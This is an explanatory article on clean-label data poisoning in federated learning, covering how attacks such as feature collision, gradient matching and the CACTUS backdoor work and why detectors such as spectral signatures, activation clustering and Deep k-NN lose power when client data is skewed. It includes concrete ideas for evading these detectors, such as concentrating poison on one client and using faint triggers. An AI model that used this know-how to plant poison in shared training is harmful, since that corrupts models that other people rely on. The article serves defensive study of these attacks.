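# Detecting clean-label poison in federated learning when clients' data differ

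## Federated learning, uneven client data and clean-label poison

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting change in the model to a coordinating server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because phones hold photos and typed messages that are good training material but that their owners would rather not upload. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

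Because the data stays with each client, only that client can inspect it. A client whose training set contains harmful examples sends the server a model update as any other client does, and the server has to decide whether to use it. The harmful examples that are hardest to catch look normal and have the correct label. Detection is even harder when honest clients hold very different data, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client, such as a hospital with unusual patients.

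### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds, and a round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes in small batches, and ends up with its own version $w_{t+1}^k$.
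3. The client sends back this version or, equivalently, its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server turns the replies into one new global model by means of an aggregation rule.

In federated averaging the rule is a mean, weighted by how many examples each client holds. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, write it both in terms of models and in terms of updates:

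$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k ,\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k .$$

Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples take part, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to some parameter are +2, −1 and +0.5, the global model's parameter moves by 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.2. The smallest client sent the largest update, but its weight reduced that update's contribution from +2 to +0.2.

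### Uneven data and Dirichlet alpha

Averaging is easiest to justify when every client's data is a random draw from one common pool, because each client's loss then equals, on average, the loss over all clients' data. Data is uneven, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when it isn't drawn this way. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes client $i$'s data by a distribution $P_i(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and classifies the differences between clients by which part of this distribution varies.

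With label skew, the class proportions $P_i(y)$ vary between clients. A heart hospital has few records of skin cancer, and most photos of wild kangaroos come from phones in Australia. With feature skew, the distribution of inputs $P_i(x)$ varies but the correct label for a given input does not, as when two people write the same digit with a different slant and stroke width. With quantity skew, only the amount of data varies, as when one person types on a phone all day and another hardly types at all. The survey also describes clients who give the same input different labels, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence. This makes it harder to identify attackers by their false labels, because honest clients supply some too.

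In experiments without an attacker, label skew does the most visible damage to training. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. In the most skewed setting, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled images. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025), which used 30 clients, found that quantity skew did not change the final model's performance and that feature skew did not change the point to which training converged.

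*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) attributes the loss of accuracy to drift. Local training fits each client's model to that client's data, so under heavy skew the models move far apart, and honest clients send conflicting updates even without an attack. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that detectors which look for outliers may struggle to distinguish this natural variation from malicious updates. A 2025 comparison of nine detectors has since measured the effect.

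Most experiments simulate label skew by dividing an ordinary dataset unequally among clients. They usually draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. The experimenter makes a separate draw for each class and divides its images among the clients in those proportions. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of one class. A single setting, alpha, controls how uneven the shares tend to be. An alpha of 0.1 gives severe skew, 0.5 gives moderate skew, and large values give nearly even shares. The table shows invented but typical draws for three clients who share 1,000 images each of cats, dogs and horses.

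| Client | Alpha 0.1 (cats / dogs / horses) | Alpha 0.5 (cats / dogs / horses) | Alpha 100 (cats / dogs / horses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 981 / 2 / 936 | 620 / 148 / 331 | 342 / 318 / 335 |
| B | 17 / 871 / 0 | 71 / 803 / 212 | 309 / 345 / 352 |
| C | 2 / 127 / 64 | 309 / 49 / 457 | 349 / 337 / 313 |

At alpha 0.1, client B has no horse images. Client C has only 193 images while client A has 1,919, so the procedure also produces quantity skew as a side effect.

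The meaning of alpha varies between papers. Hsu and colleagues draw a class mix for each client and divide alpha among the ten classes, so their alpha of 1 puts only 0.1 on each class. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) also describes a Dirichlet draw over the clients' total shares of a dataset, which simulates quantity skew without changing the class mix. Other experiments skip the Dirichlet distribution and give each client a fixed number of classes, often two. Nguyen and colleagues point out that simulating a split with a fixed alpha mostly changes label proportions and leaves out the many tiny clients and the way clients join and leave, so it can overstate accuracy and stability. They prefer natural splits such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client.

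### Clean and dirty labels, backdoors and single targets

Poisoning means tampering with training so that the finished model makes errors that benefit the attacker. A dirty-label poison has a false label, such as a photo of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label poison has a label that a human checker would accept. For example, a photo of a speed-limit sign may be correctly labelled "speed limit", but small changes to its pixels shift how the network represents it internally. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made such images for ordinary training on pooled data rather than for federated learning. One poison image was enough to control the model's answer on a chosen test image when the victim adapted an already trained network. When the victim trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 poison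 images.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues consider dirty-label poison generally easier to detect than clean-label poison, because the mismatch between data and label is more apparent. In federated learning, however, only the client can inspect its data for that mismatch.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels. This definition fits an attacker who posts doctored images online for a stranger to collect and label. It fits federated learning less well, because an attacker who owns a client can write any label there. Such an attacker who uses clean labels does so by choice, to hide the attack.

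A backdoor is a learned error that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one with correct or incorrect labels. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker might add a small yellow square to training photos of speed-limit signs and leave their labels correct. If the model learns to treat the square as evidence for "speed limit", it will later classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. In the dirty-label version, the attacker puts the square on stop signs and labels them "speed limit". Some triggers are features that inputs already have, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anything at test time. For example, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a model that learns to classify every green car as a bird.

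Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular input, such as a single photograph of a stop sign, without adding a trigger or changing that input in any other way. Usage varies, and the same survey also applies "targeted" to backdoors.

The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. For a backdoor, an experimenter adds the trigger to, say, 1,000 stop signs and counts how many the model labels as speed-limit signs. A targeted poisoning attack has only one such input, so the experimenter repeats the attack with many targets and counts the successes. Overall accuracy is no substitute because a targeted clean-label attack does not noticeably change it, as Zhu (2019) notes in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls such attacks insidiously hard to detect for the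 same reason. Both papers study attacks on a single victim's training set, outside federated learning.

### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can only add examples to a client's data. They might, for instance, hang a doctored road sign where a car's camera will photograph it. The car then trains as its maker intended, but on poisoned data. Other attackers also control the client's training. They can change the objective, train for longer, multiply the update by ten, or send made-up numbers instead of a trained update.

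*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a client's training data, from model update poisoning, in which the attacker alters the update a client sends to the server. Poisoned data always results in an altered update, so an attacker who controls the update can do everything that an attacker who controls only the data can. The survey conjectures that model update poisoning is provably stronger, but its authors knew of no formal statement of this.

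Shejwalkar and colleagues compared data poisoning with model poisoning in untargeted attacks, which try to lower overall accuracy. Their data poisoning used false labels. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. They also found that limiting the size of each client's dataset works well against data poisoning, which makes sense because the averaging formula gives more weight to clients with larger datasets. In federations of up to a hundred institutions, data poisoning had no effect.

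That reassurance does not extend to clean-label poison aimed at a single input, because it is based on overall accuracy, which such poison is designed to leave unchanged.

The two attackers also call for different defences. If the attacker has only planted examples, the client's software still runs as intended, and a check on the client can find them. But an attacker who controls the client can skip the check and report that it found no poison.

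### Who can see what

Each client can read its own examples, but the server receives only updates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that data sanitisation methods, which search a training set and remove suspicious items, do not work directly in federated learning because they need the clients' data or something that resembles it.

Often the server cannot examine individual updates either, because they can reveal private data. Wei and colleagues show how an adversary can reconstruct private training images from a client's gradients. To keep updates private, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that lets the server learn only their sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and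 C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 5 and work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A and B agree on the mask 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on 55.

- A sends 4 + 30 + 12 = 46.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 55 = 32.
- C sends 5 − 12 − 55 = −62, which is 38 modulo 100.

Each message looks random on its own, but together they add up to 116, which is 16 modulo 100, the sum of 4, 7 and 5. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and can recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out partway through.

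Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a defender needs to compare clients with one another. Some defences have workarounds. Cryptographic proofs can show that an update stays within a size limit without revealing it, and repeated secure sums can approximate one kind of median. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* leaves open which aggregation rules can run under secure aggregation in general.

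There are therefore two detection tasks. Sample detection identifies which training examples are poisoned, and doing this directly requires access to the examples. Client detection identifies which clients are malicious from the updates or models they send. Success at one does not imply success at the other. A server that correctly expels a client still does not know which of that client's examples were poisoned, and it also loses the clean ones.

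Client detection also has little signal to work with when few of a malicious client's examples are poisoned. The share that are poisoned is called the poisoned data rate. A client with 5 poisoned examples among 500 has a rate of 1%. If it makes a single training step on all its data, those five examples carry 1% of the weight in its update, and 0.1% of the weight in the global step if ten clients of equal size take part in the round. These figures are only approximate when clients make several local passes, and an attacker who controls the training can amplify the update.

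### How often an alarm is right

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. A defender can't work out from these rates alone how likely an alarm is to be right, because that also depends on how rare the poison is.

Suppose 100 clients have 500 images each, the arrangement Hsu and colleagues used, and 5 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag, on average, 4.75 of the poisoned images and about 2,500 of the 49,995 clean ones. Only about 0.2% of the flagged images would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one clean image in ten thousand.

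Counting alarms per client gives only limited help in finding the source of the poison. If one client holds all five poisoned images, it will have an average of 29.5 alarms, compared with 25 for an honest client. If false alarms occur at random, about one honest client in six will have 30 or more.

The same arithmetic applies to client detection, where the result depends on how many malicious clients the experimenter assumes. With the same two rates and one malicious client in 100, about 16% of the expelled clients are malicious. With 25 in 100, 86% are. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that leading attack papers assume up to 25% of clients are compromised. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

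## Feature-collision poison, and the detectors that work on pooled data

How much poison a detector can find depends on the trace the poison leaves. Feature collision, the best-known clean-label attack on image classifiers, starts out with a clear trace because the poisoned image looks like one class to a person, while its features in the network resemble those of another. Researchers have built detectors that look for such traces, and some found nearly all the poison in early tests. Those tests kept all the data in one place, with no clients and no uneven split, so the detector could compare each example with every other.

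### Poison Frogs

An image classifier turns each picture, layer by layer, into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called its features. The last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of these numbers. Pictures of the same kind of thing are usually close together in that space.

Poison Frogs, an attack by Shafahi and colleagues, exploits this. Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to classify a particular airplane photo as a frog. The attacker starts from an ordinary frog photo and searches for an image with a small weighted sum of two distances. The first is the distance in pixels from the frog photo, which keeps the image looking like a frog, so that a human checker labels it "frog". The second is the distance in features from the airplane photo, which moves the image into the region where the network puts airplanes. When the victim trains on the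 poison with its correct label, the classifier learns to label that spot among the airplanes "frog", and so it labels the nearby airplane photo "frog" too.

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues adapted Inception-v3, a network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, to tell dogs from fish. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one on 900 images per class plus a single poison. They repeated this for 1,099 target photos. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The attack never failed partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

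When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. Retraining changed the earlier layers, which moved the poison back among the frogs while the target airplane stayed among the airplanes. They therefore blended a faint copy of the target into each poison in the 50-poison attack. This worked in about 60% of trials that used poisoned dog images to target a bird, and in 70% of trials against the 50 airplane photos that were already hardest for the network to classify.

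A detector can look for the mismatch between the poison's label and its features, but this mismatch exists only in a network that has not yet trained on the poison. After training, the poison's features lie among those of the other frogs, and if an attack on the whole network succeeds, the target's features do too. A detector that takes its features from the poisoned model may therefore find nothing odd about the poison.

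### Poison that does not collide

Later attacks did not rely on feature collision. *MetaPoison* chooses small changes to correctly labelled images by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and measuring their effect on the target. Under the fine-tuning conditions of Poison Frogs, in which the attacker knows the network's starting weights, it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training examples. In its plots of one successful attack with five poisons, the poisons neither overlap with the target in feature space nor lie within the target's class. The paper warns that this may weaken detectors that compare an example with its neighbours, though it did not test one.

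*MetaPoison* also works when the victim trains a network from scratch, a setting in which feature collision never succeeded. With 1% of the training set poisoned, *MetaPoison* succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the classes.

Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, its gradient. If the attacker could put the airplane photo into the training set with the false label "frog", its gradient would directly train the model to make the error. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used gradient matching, altering correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered and a standard network trained from scratch, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective in the same framework. On ImageNet,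 altering 0.05% of the images was enough for an 80% success rate.

Such poison is hard to filter out because its features are distributed much like those of clean images. When Geiping and colleagues removed the most outlying images from poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, 248 of every 500 images removed were poison. These runs used 2,000 poisons. If they all belonged to one class of 5,000 images, as the attack's design implies, removing 500 images from that class at random would have caught about 200.

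### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a detector designed for backdoors with false labels, such as images of cars with a coloured pixel and the label "cat". The class "cat" then contains a large group of real cats and a small group of cars, and the method looks for the difference between the two groups' average features.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
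2. For one label at a time, collect the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of each of the $n$ examples and compute their mean $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length one, along which the features vary most around the mean.
4. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its distance from the mean along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisons, and the method removes one and a half times that many from each class.

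The method works because a gap between two groups adds to the variation along the line that joins them. If the gap is wide enough, that line dominates and $v$ points along it. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is poison, which must be less than one half, and let $\sigma^2$ be a limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The score then separates the groups almost completely if their means lie a distance $\Delta$ apart with

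$$\Delta^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The required gap grows as the poison becomes rarer. If poison makes up 5% of a class, the condition requires a gap of about 11σ. *MetaPoison* needed 25 poisons in a class of 5,000, or 0.5%, which raises the required gap to about 35σ. The detector can succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. One round of removal usually left few or none of them, and at most 57. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate fell to within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison. The detector also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class, which made the clean images more varied. All the poisoned images were mislabelled, and the paper reports no clean-label result.

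### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also search each class for two groups, but by clustering the examples. They train a network on the suspect data and take the outputs of its last hidden layer. Then, one label at a time, they compress each example's outputs to ten numbers and run 2-means, which splits the examples into the two most compact groups it can find.

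Since 2-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned classes usually split into clean and poisoned examples. A group smaller than the largest share of poison the defender expects is suspect.
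- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the points. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.15 or more, with some overlap.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. If most of the examples come out as some other class, the group is probably poison. This test proved the most reliable, though it costs an extra round of training.

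In the first two tests, the defender assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class. When this was true, Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean examples with close to 100% accuracy in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

Again, every poisoned example had a false label, and Chen and colleagues' explanation for their success depends on this. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" still produces the features of a stop sign, so 2-means separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. In a clean-label backdoor, every sign labeled "speed limit" is a speed-limit sign, so 2-means can only pick out the poisoned ones by whatever change the sticker makes to their features.

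### Nearest-neighbour label checks

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector designed for clean-label poison. It uses the mismatch that feature collision creates between an example's label and its features. For each training example, the detector finds the *k* examples with the nearest features and counts their labels. If the example's own label is not the most common one, the detector removes the example. A poisoned frog image with features close to those of airplanes has mostly airplanes for neighbours, so the detector removes it.

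The choice of *k* matters because the poisons lie close to one another and all carry the same label. With 50 poisons and a *k* of 20, a poison's nearest neighbours might all be other poisons, so the detector would keep it. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons cannot form a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* of between one and two times the size of the largest class. A much larger *k* brings in too many images from other classes, and the detector starts to discard clean data.

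On CIFAR-10, the method removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, in 16 sets of 50, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Peri and colleagues also tested it on the convex polytope attack, in which several poisons surround the target in feature space. It removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Both tests used features from a network trained only on clean data, the condition under which a collision is still detectable. Peri and colleagues say the method may fail against poison that does not cluster in this way.

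*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) improved on the convex polytope attack by placing the target near the centre of the surrounding poisons. When *k* was small, Deep k-NN removed fewer of these poisons than of those from the earlier attack.

### Later tests on clean-label poison

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) compared a nearest-neighbour check with spectral signatures on correctly labelled poison in CIFAR-10 data with classes of equal size. It counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, so the starting success rate was 100%. For feature collision, the average success rate fell to 8% with the neighbour check and 3% with spectral signatures. Both detectors did worse against bullseye polytope, where 66% of attacks still succeeded with the neighbour check and 55% with spectral signatures, and against gradient matching, where the figures were 48% and 66%. Against these two attacks,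 spectral signatures also removed so much clean data that the model's accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 65%.

That test used more poison than either detector is meant to handle. The fine-tuning set had 50 images per class, about 500 in all, and the poison amounted to 14% of that, all labeled "ship". The ship class would have had around 70 poisoned images and only 50 clean ones.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a more favourable ratio, with 500 correctly labelled poisons (a tenth of one class) in the full CIFAR-10 training set. Deep k-NN still missed most of them. It found 34 to 115 of the feature-collision poisons, depending on how strongly the attacker altered the images, and 19 to 56 of the gradient-matching poisons. It also removed about 187 clean images each time, a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

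A likely reason for the large difference from 799 out of 800 is that many of the images never reached the target in feature space. Without any defence, feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of Han and colleagues' trials, whereas Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisons that worked. The choice of *k* does not explain the difference, since Han and colleagues set *k* to the size of a class, well over twice the number of poisons.

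Even so, the attacks mostly failed after Deep k-NN had filtered the data. Gradient matching's success rate, for example, fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. The filter probably wasn't responsible for all of this reduction. In one setting it removed 205 of 50,000 images, only 19 of them poison, yet the retrained model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, and accuracy fell by a similar amount with the other detectors in that setting, which suggests that something else about the training also changed.

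Han and colleagues also ran activation clustering and SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, on four clean-label backdoors. Each attack put a trigger on 10% of the images in one class. The table gives the attack success rate after they removed the images the detector flagged and retrained the model.

| Clean-label backdoor | No detector | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
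| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Both detectors stopped Narcissus, whose trigger strongly resembles the target class to the network, though accuracy fell by about five percentage points. Activation clustering made almost no difference against the Wicked attacks, which select the images in the class that make the most effective poison. So a clean-label backdoor can leave a cluster, but an attacker has ways to avoid this. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes another way, a trigger so faint that the doctored images do not form a distinct group or leave a clear spectral signature.

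Spectral signatures have also done badly on poison without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested them on training data for code-generating models. Even with 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. Code has no class labels, so the comparison with images is loose.

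Detectors can also fail on poison with false labels if a class contains too much of it. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, gave between 1% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a trigger and the same false label. Activation clustering found 92% of the poison when 1% of the images were poisoned, 96% at 5%, and none at 10%. The spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 93% of the time at 1% but only 54.5% of the time at 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The backdoor worked 97% of the time.

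The size of the target class helps explain the sudden failure. The poison, 10% of the whole training set, added 5,000 images to a class that already had 5,000, so half of the class was poison. Tamang's version of activation clustering ignores any group larger than 35% of its class, because otherwise it would flag every clean class that happened to split in two.

The best results in *SAGE* came from its own detector, which compares each image with a few that an expert has examined. With two confirmed poisons and two confirmed clean images from each of the ten classes, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every test of targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10. It removed about 200 clean images when the clean examples covered every class, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. Under label skew, a client may have no examples of some classes for the expert to examine.

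### Cats and dogs on separate clients

To see what these detectors lose when the data stays with the clients, suppose that the clients together have 1,000 cat images and 1,000 dog images, and that one of the dog images is a feature-collision poison whose features lie in the middle of the cats'. On the pooled data, a nearest-neighbour check with *k* = 100 finds that the poison's neighbours are all cats, so the label "dog" loses the vote and the check removes the image.

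In a federation, each client can compare only its own images. Suppose the poisoned dog belongs to a client with 100 dogs and no other animals. Its nearest neighbours must all be dogs, so the check keeps it. The poison's features are as odd as before, but the check counts labels, and this client has only one, so no choice of *k* would help. A relabelling check designed for vehicles has the same restriction, because it uses only the data on each vehicle.

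A client with a few cats is better off. Say it has 30 cats and 100 dogs, and 50 of the dogs are poisoned and lie among the cats. The 100 nearest neighbours of a poisoned dog are then the 49 other poisons, the 30 cats and 21 clean dogs, so "dog" wins by 70 to 30. Peri and colleagues met this problem in pooled data when the target's class was scarce. Their detector became less reliable once that class was less than about 70% of the size of the others. They solved it by copying the scarce images until the classes were equal, which a client with no cats can't do. With 100 cats instead of 30, at least 51 of a poisoned dog's 100 nearest neighbours are cats, and the check removes it.

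An outlier score does not require cat data, because it compares dogs only with other dogs. Suppose, for simplicity, that each dog has a single feature, equal to 0 if the dog is clean and 10 if it is poisoned. If 10 of the client's 100 dogs are poisoned, the mean is 1. Each poisoned dog then scores (10 − 1)² = 81, and each clean dog scores (0 − 1)² = 1.

| Dogs compared | Poisoned dogs | Mean | Score of a poisoned dog | Score of a clean dog |
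|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client's 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 98.01 | 0.01 |
| One client's 100 | 10 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| One client's 100 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| One client's 100 | 60 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| All 1,000, pooled | 50 | 0.5 | 90.25 | 0.25 |

If one of the client's 100 dog images is poisoned, the client can spot it easily, at least when the features lie on a single line. Real features vary in hundreds of directions, and one image in 100 may be too few to make the right direction stand out. If 50 are poisoned, the mean lies halfway between the two groups and every dog gets the same score. If 60 are poisoned, the clean dogs are the outliers, and the client would delete them first. In the pooled data, however, 50 poisoned dogs are only 5% of all the dogs, and they score far higher than the clean ones. An attacker who concentrates the poison on one client can make it common there while it stays rare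 in the federation as a whole.

Activation clustering would still divide the client's dogs into two groups of 50, with a high silhouette score. But the client could not tell from the sizes which group to remove, and both groups might be honest, such as puppies and adult dogs. Mathematicians have proved that, without further assumptions, poison can be indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. Reclassification would not help either, since a model trained only on this client's remaining dogs would classify everything as a dog.

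The client's one source of knowledge about cats is the global model, which has trained on other clients' images. In the first round that includes the poison, the global model may well classify a poisoned dog image as a cat, exposing the poison. After that, the model has begun to learn from the poison too, and Poison Frogs showed that retraining can move a poisoned image's features back among those of its labelled class.

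## Two clean-label attacks tested in federated training

Poison that escapes detection on a client still has to survive the averaging. Honest clients send their own updates every round, and these can dilute or undo what the poisoned client taught the model. Most tests of whether federated attacks survive this have used false labels, even when the trigger looks natural. For example, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, edited sunglasses onto faces but labelled every such face "black hair", whatever its hair colour. Two other experiments kept all the labels correct, and the attack reportedly survived in both. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, altered harmless vehicle messages and kept their labels.

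### One malicious client among ten

Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested targeted poisoning in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a shared model, and the server picked five at random each round. The data came from CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Each client held an even, random share, so there was no label skew.

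The malicious client used gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, to alter some of its images, and left their labels correct. It waited until the model had almost converged because Yang and colleagues argue that the honest updates mostly cancel each other out by then. It also added a training penalty to keep its model close to the global one, so that its update would not stand out. Adding this penalty requires control of the client's software as well as its data.

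Yang and colleagues ran the attack ten times, with a different target image each time, and report that it always succeeded. It took longer with less poison, needing 100 rounds at a poisoned data rate of 100%, 200 rounds at 10%, and 800 rounds at 1%, with twice as many local passes. The true success rate could still be lower, since an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten trials. The paper also lists success rates of 33% and 2% for Poison Frogs in the same federation. Ten trials can't produce either figure, so the comparison must be based on some other count.

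It is also unclear whether the 1% is a share of all of a client's images or only of those in one class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each client would hold about 5,000, and 1% of those is 50, or one in 1,000 across the federation. But the attack alters only images from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and each client has about 500 of those. If the percentages refer to that class, which would explain the runs at 100%, the poison was 5 images, or one in 10,000 across the federation.

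How easily a person could spot the altered images is also uncertain. The abstract reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of over 60 decibels and a structural similarity to the originals of about 0.93, where 1 means identical. At 60 decibels, pixels typically differ by a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, which nobody could see. But the paper's table lists a ratio of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.6 for poisoned images. A ratio of 0.7 decibels would make an image unrecognisable, so the table probably contains an error, but nothing else in the paper supports the abstract's figures.

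The server would have learned little from the model's accuracy, which fell by only 0.2% from 95%. But a client that takes part in half of 800 rounds sends about 400 updates, and a server that kept a record of each client's updates could search them for a small but persistent bias.

Yang and colleagues also report 100% attack success when the server replaced plain averaging with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, or with one of three related rules, but the evidence is weak. The columns of the table do not match their headings, and the numbers are almost identical to those for plain averaging. If the numbers are real measurements, each rule was tested with a different amount of poison, and only one of the four was tested at the 1% rate. The result would be bad for defenders if it held, because evenly spread data should suit Krum. Honest updates then resemble one another,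 so a malicious one stands out more.

### Correct labels with a false training objective

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *CACTUS*, describe a clean-label backdoor for decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each participant, or node, receives its neighbours' models and combines them with its own by an aggregation rule. The triggers are things that might occur naturally in the data:

- **Speech.** A cough in recordings of the word "stop".
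- **Text.** A phrase about sources or evidence in the titles of Reddit posts about the war in Ukraine, which a model sorts by point of view.
- **Device behaviour.** Shifts in five of 31 measurements from a small computer that may be infected with malware.
- **Faces.** Sunglasses on people with black hair.

A recording of "stop" with a cough in it is still correctly labeled "stop". The attack succeeds if the model classifies a different word, such as "go", as "stop" when the recording contains a cough.

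The false association comes from the training objective. A malicious node measures how the cough shifts the network's internal representation of "stop". It then adds the same shift to its representations of other words and trains the network to classify the results as "stop". The altered representations exist only during the computation, so someone who inspected the node's stored data would find coughs, perhaps suspiciously many, but no false labels. To find the attack, they would have to examine the training code or the model the node sends out. Feng and Stiller don't report how well the same recordings work under ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success is due to the data.

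The main tests ran for 20 rounds on ten nodes, three of them malicious, with evenly spread data and every node connected to every other. On speech data with plain averaging, the attack success rate rose from 4% at round 5 to 31% at round 10 and 95% at round 20. Averaged over nine aggregation rules, the attack lowered accuracy on clean speech by only 0.09 percentage points, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed it.

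The choice of rule mattered far more, as the attack success rates on honest nodes show.

| Aggregation rule | Speech | Text | Device behaviour | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4% | 78.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Median | 87.5% | 78.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.5% | 78.6% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
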